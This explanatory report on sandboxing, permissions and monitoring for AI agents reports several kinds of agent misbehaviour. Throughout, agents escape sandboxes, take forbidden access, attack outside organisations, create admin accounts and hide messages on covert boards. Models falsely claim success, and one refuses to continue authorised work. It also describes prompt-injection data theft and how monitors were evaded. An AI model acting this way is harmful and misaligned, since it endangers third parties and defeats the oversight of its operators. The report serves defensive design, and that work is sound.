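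Each container runs inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel and no known weaknesses. The flag is in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escapes the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine, so its escape doesn't endanger the researchers' own systems. The model can run commands in the container. The researchers tell it to escape but not which weakness is present, and nobody monitors or interrupts it.

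A run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact flag. This strict rule was necessary because some models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims.

An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. Each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. The table gives the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest models in the first round.

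| Difficulty | Scenarios | Specialist's estimated time | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Nearly every run, judging from the totals |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each (95% interval 26% to 56%) |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0% |

Across all 18 scenarios, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%, although Marchand and colleagues give 56% for Opus 4.5 in a later passage. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of runs, mostly because it could exploit simple misconfigurations but could not complete escapes that needed many steps.

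### Token budgets and newer models

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar each, so a hostile user could afford many of them. This pattern is an average over different weaknesses, and attempts on a single weakness may go from never succeeding to succeeding often once the budget passes some threshold. A model that fails with 100,000 tokens may therefore succeed with a million. An operator testing a sandbox with a model should give it at least the budget that the deployed agent will have, including retries.

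AISI's March announcement, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios. Within about two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview had solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. The table shows how often four of the newer models failed.

| Model | Failed runs out of 90 | Failed runs in which the model had broken its sandbox |
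|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in about 84% of its runs. This is the figure to compare with 49% or 56% for Opus 4.5, because solving every scenario at least once in five attempts is an easier standard. Part of the improvement may still come from Mythos Preview's budget, which was 40 times as large.

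All of Mythos Preview's failures involved a sandbox that had stopped responding, typically because the model had run a destructive attack. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure to escape because it would attract attention and stop the agent in a real deployment. That is right for measuring escapes, but an operator who runs several customers' sandboxes on one machine might see it differently, since some crashes took down the whole virtual machine. In a boundary test, crashing the host breaks the resource limit even if the program never reads a file outside its container.

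A low score can also have little to do with the sandbox. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped using its tools before the budget ran out, and it often refused to continue without explicit authorisation. If a tester put GPT-5.2 in a weak sandbox and saw no escape, the result might reflect the model's reluctance rather than the sandbox's strength.

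### Known weaknesses and unknown ones

SandboxEscapeBench inserts a weakness into the sandbox and prompts the model to escape, so its results measure only the model's ability to escape. They don't estimate how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses or how often an agent would try to escape unprompted.

The results still show quite decisively that operators can no longer assume a model will fail to find or use known misconfigurations and unpatched flaws. In one experiment, telling the models which weakness was present roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 at larger budgets, so keeping a weakness secret gives unreliable protection. The practical response is to find and close every known weakness, and Marchand and colleagues advise treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

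The benchmark cannot show how well a sandbox would withstand attacks that exploit unpublished flaws. It covers only documented weaknesses, so that results are comparable and every scenario has a verified solution. It also excludes attacks on the virtual machine itself. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests, which helps against models that have memorised the public ones, but no test set can include a flaw that its designers don't know about.

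More clean runs don't solve this problem. The 3/n bound applies to agent tests because runs of the same task resemble one another. Attempts to breach a sandbox don't randomly sample all its possible flaws, so a thousand failures with familiar methods don't give a comparable bound on the chance that an unfamiliar method works.

During development, models found four escape routes the researchers had not intended. Two used default login credentials for the virtual machine, and two used published kernel flaws other than the one under test. Security specialists had built these environments to study escapes, yet they overlooked publicly known weaknesses. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down, and that some have left a sandbox just to complete a task.

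An operator can borrow the nested design to look for such oversights. The operator runs the container with its real configuration, adding no weaknesses, inside a disposable virtual machine that holds the flag, then instructs a strong model to escape and gives it a generous budget. Any escape reveals a gap that needs fixing. A failed attempt is worth recording, but it shows only that one model didn't find a way out on that occasion.

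### What an agent can learn from inside

Information can also leak into a sandbox. AISI tested this by placing OpenClaw on its research platform and telling it to learn all it could about how and why someone had deployed it there. At first, the researchers blocked all outside network access except through internal services that supplied the language models.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* explains how the agent identified the institute and one of its staff. The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and worked out the employee's full name from a username. It identified AISI's cloud provider from hardware identifiers, and learned from its own settings files how the platform routed and authenticated its requests to the models. One request to a permitted service returned the names of over a thousand models that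 AISI had adapted for research, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate history of the institute's research themes.

The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When they added a proxy, an intermediary meant to hide AISI's internal addresses, the agent went around it and identified AISI from certificates elsewhere.

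This was a test of confidentiality, which the agent could fail without reaching the host. The leak counts as a sandbox-level risk only if the specification ruled out identifying the institute or its staff.

The leak matters because an agent that also uses outside services could pass the information on, either through its own reasoning or because of a prompt injection. Details of the internal systems could also help the agent find something to attack. AISI adds that removing every detail may not stop an agent from recognising a test, because an unusually empty environment can look like a test.

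A script is less useful for this check than for the other boundary checks. It can search the sandbox for the institute's name, but it won't identify a person from a username and a few other clues. The tester should list the facts that must stay hidden, ask a capable agent to discover them, and compare its answers with the list. AISI told its agent to investigate, so the study shows what an agent could find but doesn't measure how often one would look during ordinary work.

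### Scoring sandboxes

A buyer comparing several products would find a published score more convenient than a set of tests. The most developed scoring scheme is probably *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which the Coder executive applied to the OpenAI incident. Its seven layers are isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can adjust it.

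The scores for all seven layers form a "fingerprint", which is more informative than a single grade. E2B, for example, scores 4 for isolation because each sandbox runs in a small virtual machine, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment. A buyer can see from these scores that strong isolation would not protect those secrets.

On the strength scale, a limit scores only 1 if the program inside the sandbox can ignore it. One example is a setting that tells programs to send their traffic through a filter. A test script that follows the setting will report that the filter works, even though a hostile program will bypass it by connecting directly. The test script therefore has to ignore such settings too.

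George Fahmy, who published the taxonomy in March 2026, is the founder and chief executive of Stakpak, according to AI Native DevCon's speaker page *George Fahmy*. He lists Stakpak's agent beside the taxonomy among his projects. Stakpak's product Warden is one of the 26 that the taxonomy scores, and in Fahmy's first example of combining products, Warden fills the gaps in E2B. Warden's scores are modest, with nothing above 2 for strength and a 0 for resource limits, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a vendor still chose the layers and the scale. The public can propose corrections to the scheme, and Fahmy describes version 1.0 as awaiting community review.

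A bigger problem is that nearly all the scores come from documentation and not from hands-on tests, as the Coder executive, who likes the scheme, notes in TechRadar. The scoring instructions in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* include a warning that such scores are preliminary and no substitute for a security audit. A score also describes a product's mechanism, but an operator needs to know about a particular installation. For example, a virtual machine that deserves a 4 offers little protection if someone has shared the wrong folder with it.

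Fahmy's method for combining products has a similar weakness. For each layer, it takes the higher of the two strength scores, so adding a product can never lower the result. But two products can interfere with each other, or a protection can stop working because it now runs inside a sandbox where the agent has full control. The combined score therefore means little until someone tests the products together.

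The scores also don't separate deliberate choices from failures, as the agent and sandbox split does. An open network scores 0 whether the operator opened it on purpose or by accident. This makes the taxonomy useful for reviewing a specification. It would have drawn attention to the open internet connection in AISI's July test, which a boundary test would have passed. But it cannot replace the boundary test. By the Coder executive's account, the scheme treats data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. He gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which meets the threshold for that layer, but the agents still got through it.

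## Setting permissions and isolation

An operator can reduce an agent-level risk by declaring less access in the specification, or by adding a check before the agent uses the access it has. To reduce a sandbox-level risk, the operator has to make the sandbox enforce the existing specification. A firewall rule reduces an agent-level risk if it blocks a site the specification used to allow, and a sandbox-level risk if it blocks a site the specification never allowed.

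Neither kind of control can replace the other. Even a perfect sandbox will let the office assistant email the salary review to the wrong Anna. An open port is still a risk when the agent behaves well in tests, because coding agents install packages and run programs that strangers wrote. A malicious package can use the port even if the agent never does, and the agent's training doesn't restrict what the package's code can do.

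### Declaring less access

The first way to reduce an agent's permissions is to remove tools that the task does not need. In Goel's experiment, an allowlist of tools was the remedy for agents that used the command line when they only needed to handle files. But removing other tools achieves little if the agent keeps a command line, which can do most of what they did. NVIDIA points out that the harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see or control the programs that the command launches. Limits on an agent with a command line therefore have to come from the operating system, which applies them to every program in the sandbox.

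An agent's access should be read-only unless its task involves changing something. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to a production database. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. The third setting suits filing, although the agent could presumably still ruin a document by overwriting it.

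Read-only access stops an agent from changing files but not from leaking them. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a mode in which a coding agent works on a private copy of a project and cannot alter the original. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including files containing passwords that the developer kept out of version control.

Credentials should grant only what the task needs and expire soon after it ends. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding others as needed through a broker, a separate program that issues short-lived tokens on request. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but the agent can still do anything the token allows until it expires, so the token's permissions matter more than its expiry date.

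Spending and rate limits cap the size of a loss without making it less likely. If a customer-service agent can refund at most £50 at a time and £500 a day, wrongful refunds can cost at most £500 a day. The payment system has to enforce the cap, since an agent can miscount or ignore a figure in its prompt. Goel also recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when something goes wrong. These limits work for harm that builds up over many actions, but they would not protect the salary review, because one email is enough to leak it.

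Limiting an agent's access also works when nobody recognises an instruction as harmful. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had started the task in good faith, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and the employee might well have approved each step. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials folder out of reach.

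### Human approval

Some access is both dangerous and necessary, such as the ability to send payments for an agent that pays invoices. For such actions, the harness can hold the tool call until a person approves it, which makes it more likely that someone stops the harm in time. Approval is most useful before irreversible actions, such as sending money, publishing something, or deleting records that have no backup.

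The main weakness of asking users to approve each action is that they stop reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests were presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. The share of harmful requests that users catch would be a better measure of how carefully they review.

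Anthropic then put the agent's commands in a sandbox that lets it write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. The agent no longer had to ask about actions within those limits, and permission requests fell by 84%. This reduced an agent-level risk indirectly, because the user had fewer requests to review and more time for each.

Anthropic has also automated some approvals with a classifier. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic describes the classifier as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, which seems right given how many overeager actions it misses.

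The reviewer also has to understand the request. Anthropic expects a software developer to be able to judge a command, but not an office worker, so Cowork relies on a fixed boundary instead. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing a wrong recipient in "Send the salary review to Anna Berg in Sales", but not in a raw tool call with an address in the middle.

NVIDIA says that software should ask again every time an action would break the sandbox's default limits, because remembering one legitimate approval could let a later attack through. This advice conflicts with the need to avoid tiring the reviewer, unless few actions require approval. NVIDIA's answer is to sort actions in advance:

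- Company-wide rules block access to the most sensitive files, and no user can approve an exception.
- The agent can read and write in its project folder without asking, except for configuration files.
- Specific operations that the work requires, such as reading one particular key, are on an allowlist.
- The software refuses everything else unless a person approves that one instance.

Requiring human approval slows an agent down even when the reviewer is careful, and an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. Goel rates human approval high for security but low for autonomy, and adds that it cannot prevent errors in operations that someone has already approved.

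### Making the sandbox enforce the specification

The network should block every connection that the operator has not listed. The list will grow as projects need new sites, and somebody should check each addition. The University of Cambridge's provisional guidance, *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, suggests keeping each project's list in a file beside its code. A colleague then sees any new site during ordinary code review.

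A single entry on a network allowlist can expose a user's files. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because Cowork has to contact them. Anthropic learned from an outside report that a malicious file in a user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

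Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to do anything possible at that address. Its new filter accepts only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. This case would be agent-level if the specification had allowed "Anthropic's servers", and combined if it had allowed only "the user's account at Anthropic". The narrower wording is better because it would have given a tester a reason to try another account's key.

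Secrets should stay outside the sandbox where possible. Docker's product keeps the keys for AI services on the host and adds them to outgoing requests, so a program that takes over the sandbox can't copy them, though it may still be able to use them. By default, the product also connects the sandbox to a program on the host that holds the keys developers use to log in to other machines. These keys never enter the sandbox either, but any process inside can use that program to log in or sign data with them. The operator therefore has to decide whether the agent should have the access a key grants, even if it can never read the key.

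Shared folders are another common gap. By default, AISI's Inspect does not allow a Docker container write access to folders on the host. With write access to even one folder, a malicious agent could rewrite the sandbox's settings file and give later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended.

Harm can spread between sandboxes through services they share. Docker's *Security model* describes an optional shared store of "skills", which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. A sandbox with write access to the store can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later runs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management software Kubernetes, recommends a new sandbox for each session because a sandbox that persists across users can pass contamination from one user to the next.

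### AISI's three axes of isolation

How tight these controls need to be depends on the task. The sandboxing protocol that accompanies AISI's toolkit classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host or compromising it.
- Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can interact with, including the internet.

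A strong setting on one axis does not make up for a weak one on another. In AISI's July test, the virtual machines kept the agents off the institute's other systems, but the open network let them reach strangers.

Choosing the tools is mostly a decision about declared access, so it affects agent-level risk. Host isolation mostly affects sandbox-level risk. The network axis affects both, because the operator has to decide which destinations to allow and then block the rest.

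AISI's toolkit supports Docker for getting started, Kubernetes for more complex environments, and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. AISI intends the senior person responsible and the technical leads to choose among these for each evaluation. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) describes the aim as matching containment to the risk of the work.

### METR's strict and standard levels

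Hawk, the platform METR uses to run Inspect tests, combines host and network isolation into two levels. At both levels, a sandbox starts without internet access and cannot reach other evaluations. The table, based on METR's documentation, shows how the levels differ.

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | Usually an ordinary container | gVisor or a small virtual machine |
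| Privileges | The task's containers keep theirs, within basic limits | Hawk removes most of them, and programs cannot gain new ones |
| Network | The task can grant itself internet access | Only the evaluator can grant access |

Strict rejects any task that requests internet access when the evaluator has allowed none, turns off the network rules, chooses its own DNS server (the service that translates site names into addresses), or adds test cases while it runs. Tests in which a human does the task cannot use strict either, because the person would have no way to log in. Rejecting these tasks is inconvenient but much safer than starting a run with a control missing.

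Even at the "strict" level, an evaluator can give agents access to the whole internet with one setting. Any harm the agents then did online would be agent-level, as it was in AISI's July test.

None of METR's stronger sandboxes can give an agent access to a graphics processor (GPU), which many machine-learning tasks need. The strict setting therefore rejects any task that requests a GPU unless the evaluator explicitly allows it. If the evaluator does, the part of the task that uses the GPU runs in an ordinary container, and the other strict controls stay on. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using dedicated machines. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on one developer's laptop, makes the same compromise because giving a virtual machine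 access to the GPU was too cumbersome.

A model provider's own tools bypass the sandbox's network rules. Hawk can optionally restrict these tools on the connection to the model, but only in strict runs with restricted credentials. The restriction rejects requests for the provider's web search and web fetching tools, and for code execution with network access. It also rejects any request that refers to an image or file by its web address, though evaluators can still send the file itself. The error message does not name the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read the message.

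### Whose kernel serves the agent's system calls?

People call both containers and virtual machines "isolated", but shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) points out that they have different boundaries and fail in different ways. The clearest way to compare them is by which kernel handles the agent's system calls. A program needs a system call to open a file, start another program or send data. A flaw in how the kernel handles that call can give the program control of everything the kernel runs.

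In an ordinary container, system calls go to the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it.

gVisor puts its own kernel in between. gVisor's documentation describes this as a reimplementation of much of Linux, written from scratch in a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It handles the agent's calls itself and makes only limited calls to the host's kernel. An attack written for the Linux kernel therefore hits different code, and an attacker who takes over that code still has to get from there to the host.

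A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over this kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation for this reason. It considers gVisor better than sharing the host's kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

| Sandbox | Whose kernel serves the calls | Speed | Compatibility |
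|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | Close to normal | Runs most Linux software and can use GPUs |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, running as a program on the host | Little overhead for calculation, more for frequent system calls | Some programs fail where gVisor differs from Linux |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own | Takes time to start and needs its own memory | Runs most Linux software, but often without GPUs |

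Sandboxing often slows agents only slightly because they spend so much time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, measured gVisor's overhead at about 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20% to 40% for sequential file reads. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice either. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox, objects that starting a container or microVM is excessive for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. That objection is fair if an agent needs a new sandbox for every short command, but it matters much less if one sandbox lasts a whole session. Operators can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready.

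Some slowness that seems to come from virtualisation is caused by monitoring. On the most restricted network setting for one of METR's microVMs, a loop that started one program after another managed about 35 starts a second on half a processor. The same virtual machine with an ordinary network managed about 410. The restricted version was slower because it waits until it has recorded each program start. With 64 such loops running at once, the two were equally fast.

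Compatibility problems can be harder to predict. Another of METR's microVMs does not run 32-bit programs by default, and a web browser inside it fails unless the user turns off the browser's own sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) introduces a microVM for coding agents on Macs and compares it with four other products on 23 tests of what users could do. SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers chose the tests and caution that the results apply only to the usability problems they tested.

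An incompatible sandbox can also distort evaluation results. When a programming task fails under gVisor, the model may have made a mistake or gVisor may have behaved differently from Linux. In gVisor's account of investigating such failures, the first step is to check whether the task also fails in an ordinary container. An evaluator who skips this check may blame the model for a fault in the sandbox.

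Another drawback of virtual machines is that they can make agents harder for companies to monitor. The isolation that contained Cowork also kept out the security software that Anthropic's business customers run on their computers, so those customers could not see what the agent was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

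The results of Marchand and colleagues are a strong reason to use gVisor or a microVM instead of an ordinary container for an agent that runs code it wrote or downloaded. The choice between those two probably matters less than the components around them. Anthropic reports that its virtual machines and gVisor have held up well, but that the network filter it built itself failed.

### Internet access in tests

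Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic, especially when it removes internet access. AISI built its toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too limited. Some could run Python code securely but blocked the internet or the file system. AISI also notes that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need for a long task. An agent without internet access may fail only because it could not download a program, leading the evaluator to underestimate it. An offline test also leaves out much of the risk if the deployed agent will have internet access.

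The case against giving agents open internet access during tests is that they could harm people who never agreed to take part. The July incidents showed that agents can attack these people even when the evaluator intended the connection only for downloads. Tests of hacking ability carry the most risk, because evaluators tell the model to attack something and often switch off its classifiers first. Open access can also spoil the measurement, since agents can look up solutions or leave notes for later runs.

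Most tests don't have to choose between full internet access and none. If agents need the internet to download tools, the evaluator can put the tools in the sandbox beforehand or allow access to a few named sites. If they need websites to interact with, simulated ones may be enough. These options take work and are less realistic than the open internet. For hacking tests with classifiers off, the lost realism is worth accepting, because the people who could be harmed gain nothing from a more accurate score. For an office assistant that will browse the web in deployment, a supervised test with read-only internet access is easier to justify.

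### Matching the control to the risk

The last column of the table lists what can still go wrong when each control works as intended.

| Risk | Class | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant emails a file to the wrong person | Agent | Let it write drafts only, or require approval that shows the file and recipient | The reviewer approves without reading |
| Hidden instructions make an agent send out private data | Agent | Reduce what it can read and where it can send data | Leaks through the services it still needs |
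| A coding agent deletes live records | Agent | Give it a test database, or read-only access to the live one | Loss of test data, and leaks of anything it can read |
| A customer-service agent refunds too much | Agent | Cap refunds in the payment system | Losses up to the cap |
| A calendar bot's token opens every calendar, against the specification | Sandbox | Issue a short-lived token for the requester's calendar | Mistakes in that calendar |
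| A kernel crash in one sandbox stops other customers' work | Sandbox | Give each customer a separate kernel, and limit resources | Flaws in the hypervisor |
| A container exposes another customer's files | Sandbox | Use a new sandbox for each session, with no shared folders | Errors in the software that sets up sandboxes |
| An agent finds an undeclared route to the internet | Combined | Refuse egress by default, close the route, and choose a model that stops when blocked | Unknown routes, especially through permitted services |
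| An agent in an offline test uses the provider's web search | Combined | Reject the tool on the connection to the model | New provider tools that the filter does not recognise |

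## Monitoring and stopping a run

Permissions and isolation limit what an agent can do, while monitoring limits how long it can keep doing it. Monitoring affects the stopping term in the harm formula, so it works best against harm that takes hours or days. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had internet access for about three days before they broke in.

### What to watch for each class

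Agent-level harm, such as the email to the wrong Anna, looks like permitted activity in a network monitor. The evidence is in the tool call, which names the recipient; the transcript, which contains the user's request; and the mail server's record of sent messages. Usually a person or a language model has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. A script can do simpler checks, such as listing every recipient outside the company or counting the records the agent deleted.

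A sandbox-level failure often leaves traces that a monitor can detect without information about the agent's task. In OpenAI's investigation, the first trace was a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Responders later found an unauthorised user account, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings. The last alert came from unusual requests to the system that manages identities and access.

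| Class | Where to look | Example signs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-level | Tool calls, transcripts, sent messages, changed records | A recipient the user never named, or more deletions than the task needs |
| Sandbox-level | Network traffic, accounts, processes, configuration | A connection to an unlisted address, a new administrator, or a program nobody installed |
| Combined | Both sets of records, matched by time | A refused connection, then attempts through other routes |

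A single refused connection may only be a program checking for updates, but a series of attempts by different routes shows that the agent is looking for a way out of the sandbox and that the sandbox has blocked it so far.

The agent must not be able to access the logs or the monitor's credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. The safest setup copies each log entry immediately to a separate system that no credential in the sandbox can open.

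OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it deserves attention.

### How the test incidents came to light

| Organisation | Harmful activity | How it came to light | When the runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25–28 July | General security monitoring flagged traffic on 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
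| Anthropic | From April | A review of 141,006 past runs, begun on 23 July | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July |
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | A security alert on 19 July, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July | Responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert |

AISI's case was agent-level, but a network monitor caught it, partly by luck. The agent sent data through the Tor anonymity network, which stood out from ordinary traffic, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Within minutes of the alert, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and they soon found the malicious code it had proposed on GitHub. AISI then ended every run and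 isolated the machines involved.

Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. It found its first three incidents by 24 July, about three months after the earliest of them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything, so an operator cannot rely on victims to report an incident. PyPI's security systems, however, automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package.

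OpenAI had several chances to link its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating the alert from the day before, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation.

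The delay between the 19 July alert and the first stopped run also caused harm. During those hours, agents read the 956 secrets and created another administrator account.

Agent-level harm in past runs can go undetected for much longer. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal while researching public spending on medicines on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

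### The alert of 27 June

The port sweep triggered an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders correctly identified the run that caused the alert, but that didn't show the run had stayed within its declared access. Their advice may have come from mistaking the port sweep for part of the exercise, which is easy to do in a hacking test. But the alert pointed to a combined risk under the as-specified question, because OpenAI meant the package service only to supply software. The responders should have closed the gap first.

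Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before the alert and had created two administrator accounts within half an hour. If responders had suspected a boundary failure, they would have had a reason to look for new accounts. They discovered the compromise only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the service unavailable. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the later attack, because the agents eventually got out through a different flaw, but the full investigation would probably have started eight days earlier.

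Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the significance of these observations was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident. Their repair wiped the message board only as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

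### How many alerts are real?

Stopping a run after every alert would be an easy policy to accept if most alerts were real. When harmful runs are rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
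- 99,900 runs are harmless, and the monitor flags 999 of them.
- The monitor raises 1,089 alerts, of which 90, or about 8%, are real.

In general, if r is the share of runs that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags:

Share of alerts that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The result depends heavily on r. The table keeps the same imaginary monitor and changes only the rate of harmful runs. Two of the rates come from the 2026 incidents.

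| Rate of harmful runs | Real alerts per 100,000 runs | False alerts per 100,000 runs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 (six bad runs in Anthropic's first review) | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 8.2% (AISI's July test) | 7,380 | 918 | 89% |

The same alert therefore deserves more trust in a hacking test with open internet access than in a mixed collection of runs. It also deserves more trust when the agent is stuck. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator with limited staff should have them read alerts from stuck agents first.

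The 1% in this example is the false-alarm rate for a whole run. If a monitor checks every turn and wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, a harmless run of 200 turns has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the rate for the whole run at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 20,000.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, the 1,089 alerts shrink to about 86 real and 50 false, so 63% are real. But the two checks together catch only about 86 of the 100 harmful runs, down from 90 with the first check alone. This calculation assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is optimistic if both use similar models.

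### Who is told, and who may stop a run

Even an alert that is probably false can justify a pause. If p is the chance that the alert is real, L the harm a pause would prevent if it is real, and C the harm caused by pausing, then a pause is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. If p is 8%, L must be more than 12.5 times C. An attack on another company is easily that much worse than an hour's delay to a test, but a badly named file may not be.

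When an alert arrives, nobody knows its class yet. The person who runs the agent can judge whether the action was in scope, and the person who runs the sandbox can judge whether the access matched the specification. Neither can rule out both kinds of risk alone, which suggests the following rule:

1. Every serious alert goes to both people at the same time.
2. Either of them can pause the run without asking anyone.
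3. The run continues only if both can explain, by reference to the scope and the specification, why the activity was acceptable.
4. If they cannot do so within a fixed time, or nobody answers, the run pauses automatically.

The activity on 27 June would have failed the third step, because the specification did not make the package service a route into the network. The rule also needs a reporting route for people who notice something without an alert, like the team that saw the message board in May. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI employees can now flag possible incidents for the company's safety and alignment teams to investigate.

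The time limit should depend on how quickly the harm can happen. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes and gives responders another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, for a total of an hour. Mythos 5's package was online for about that long, and 15 systems ran it in that time. If an agent can publish software or send money, the run should pause before people investigate. The operator of a deployed product may be able to suspend one ability and leave the rest working, so that the office assistant can still read files but not send email.

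Stopping a model does not remove what it has left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A different model had already used key material left over from earlier runs to regain administrator access. The responders also needed a complete list of where the research model was running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that model's family, but it found another version on 29 July.

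Before ending a run, responders should save the logs and revoke the agent's credentials. A restart should require both people in the rule to agree and the sandbox to be retested, since agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI's July restart.

### What the three organisations have changed

AISI's planned live monitoring will be able to block out-of-scope actions as well as flag them. Anthropic is expanding its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts and improving its tools for investigating them. Nobody was watching the agents' behaviour closely while the tests ran, and both changes address that weakness.

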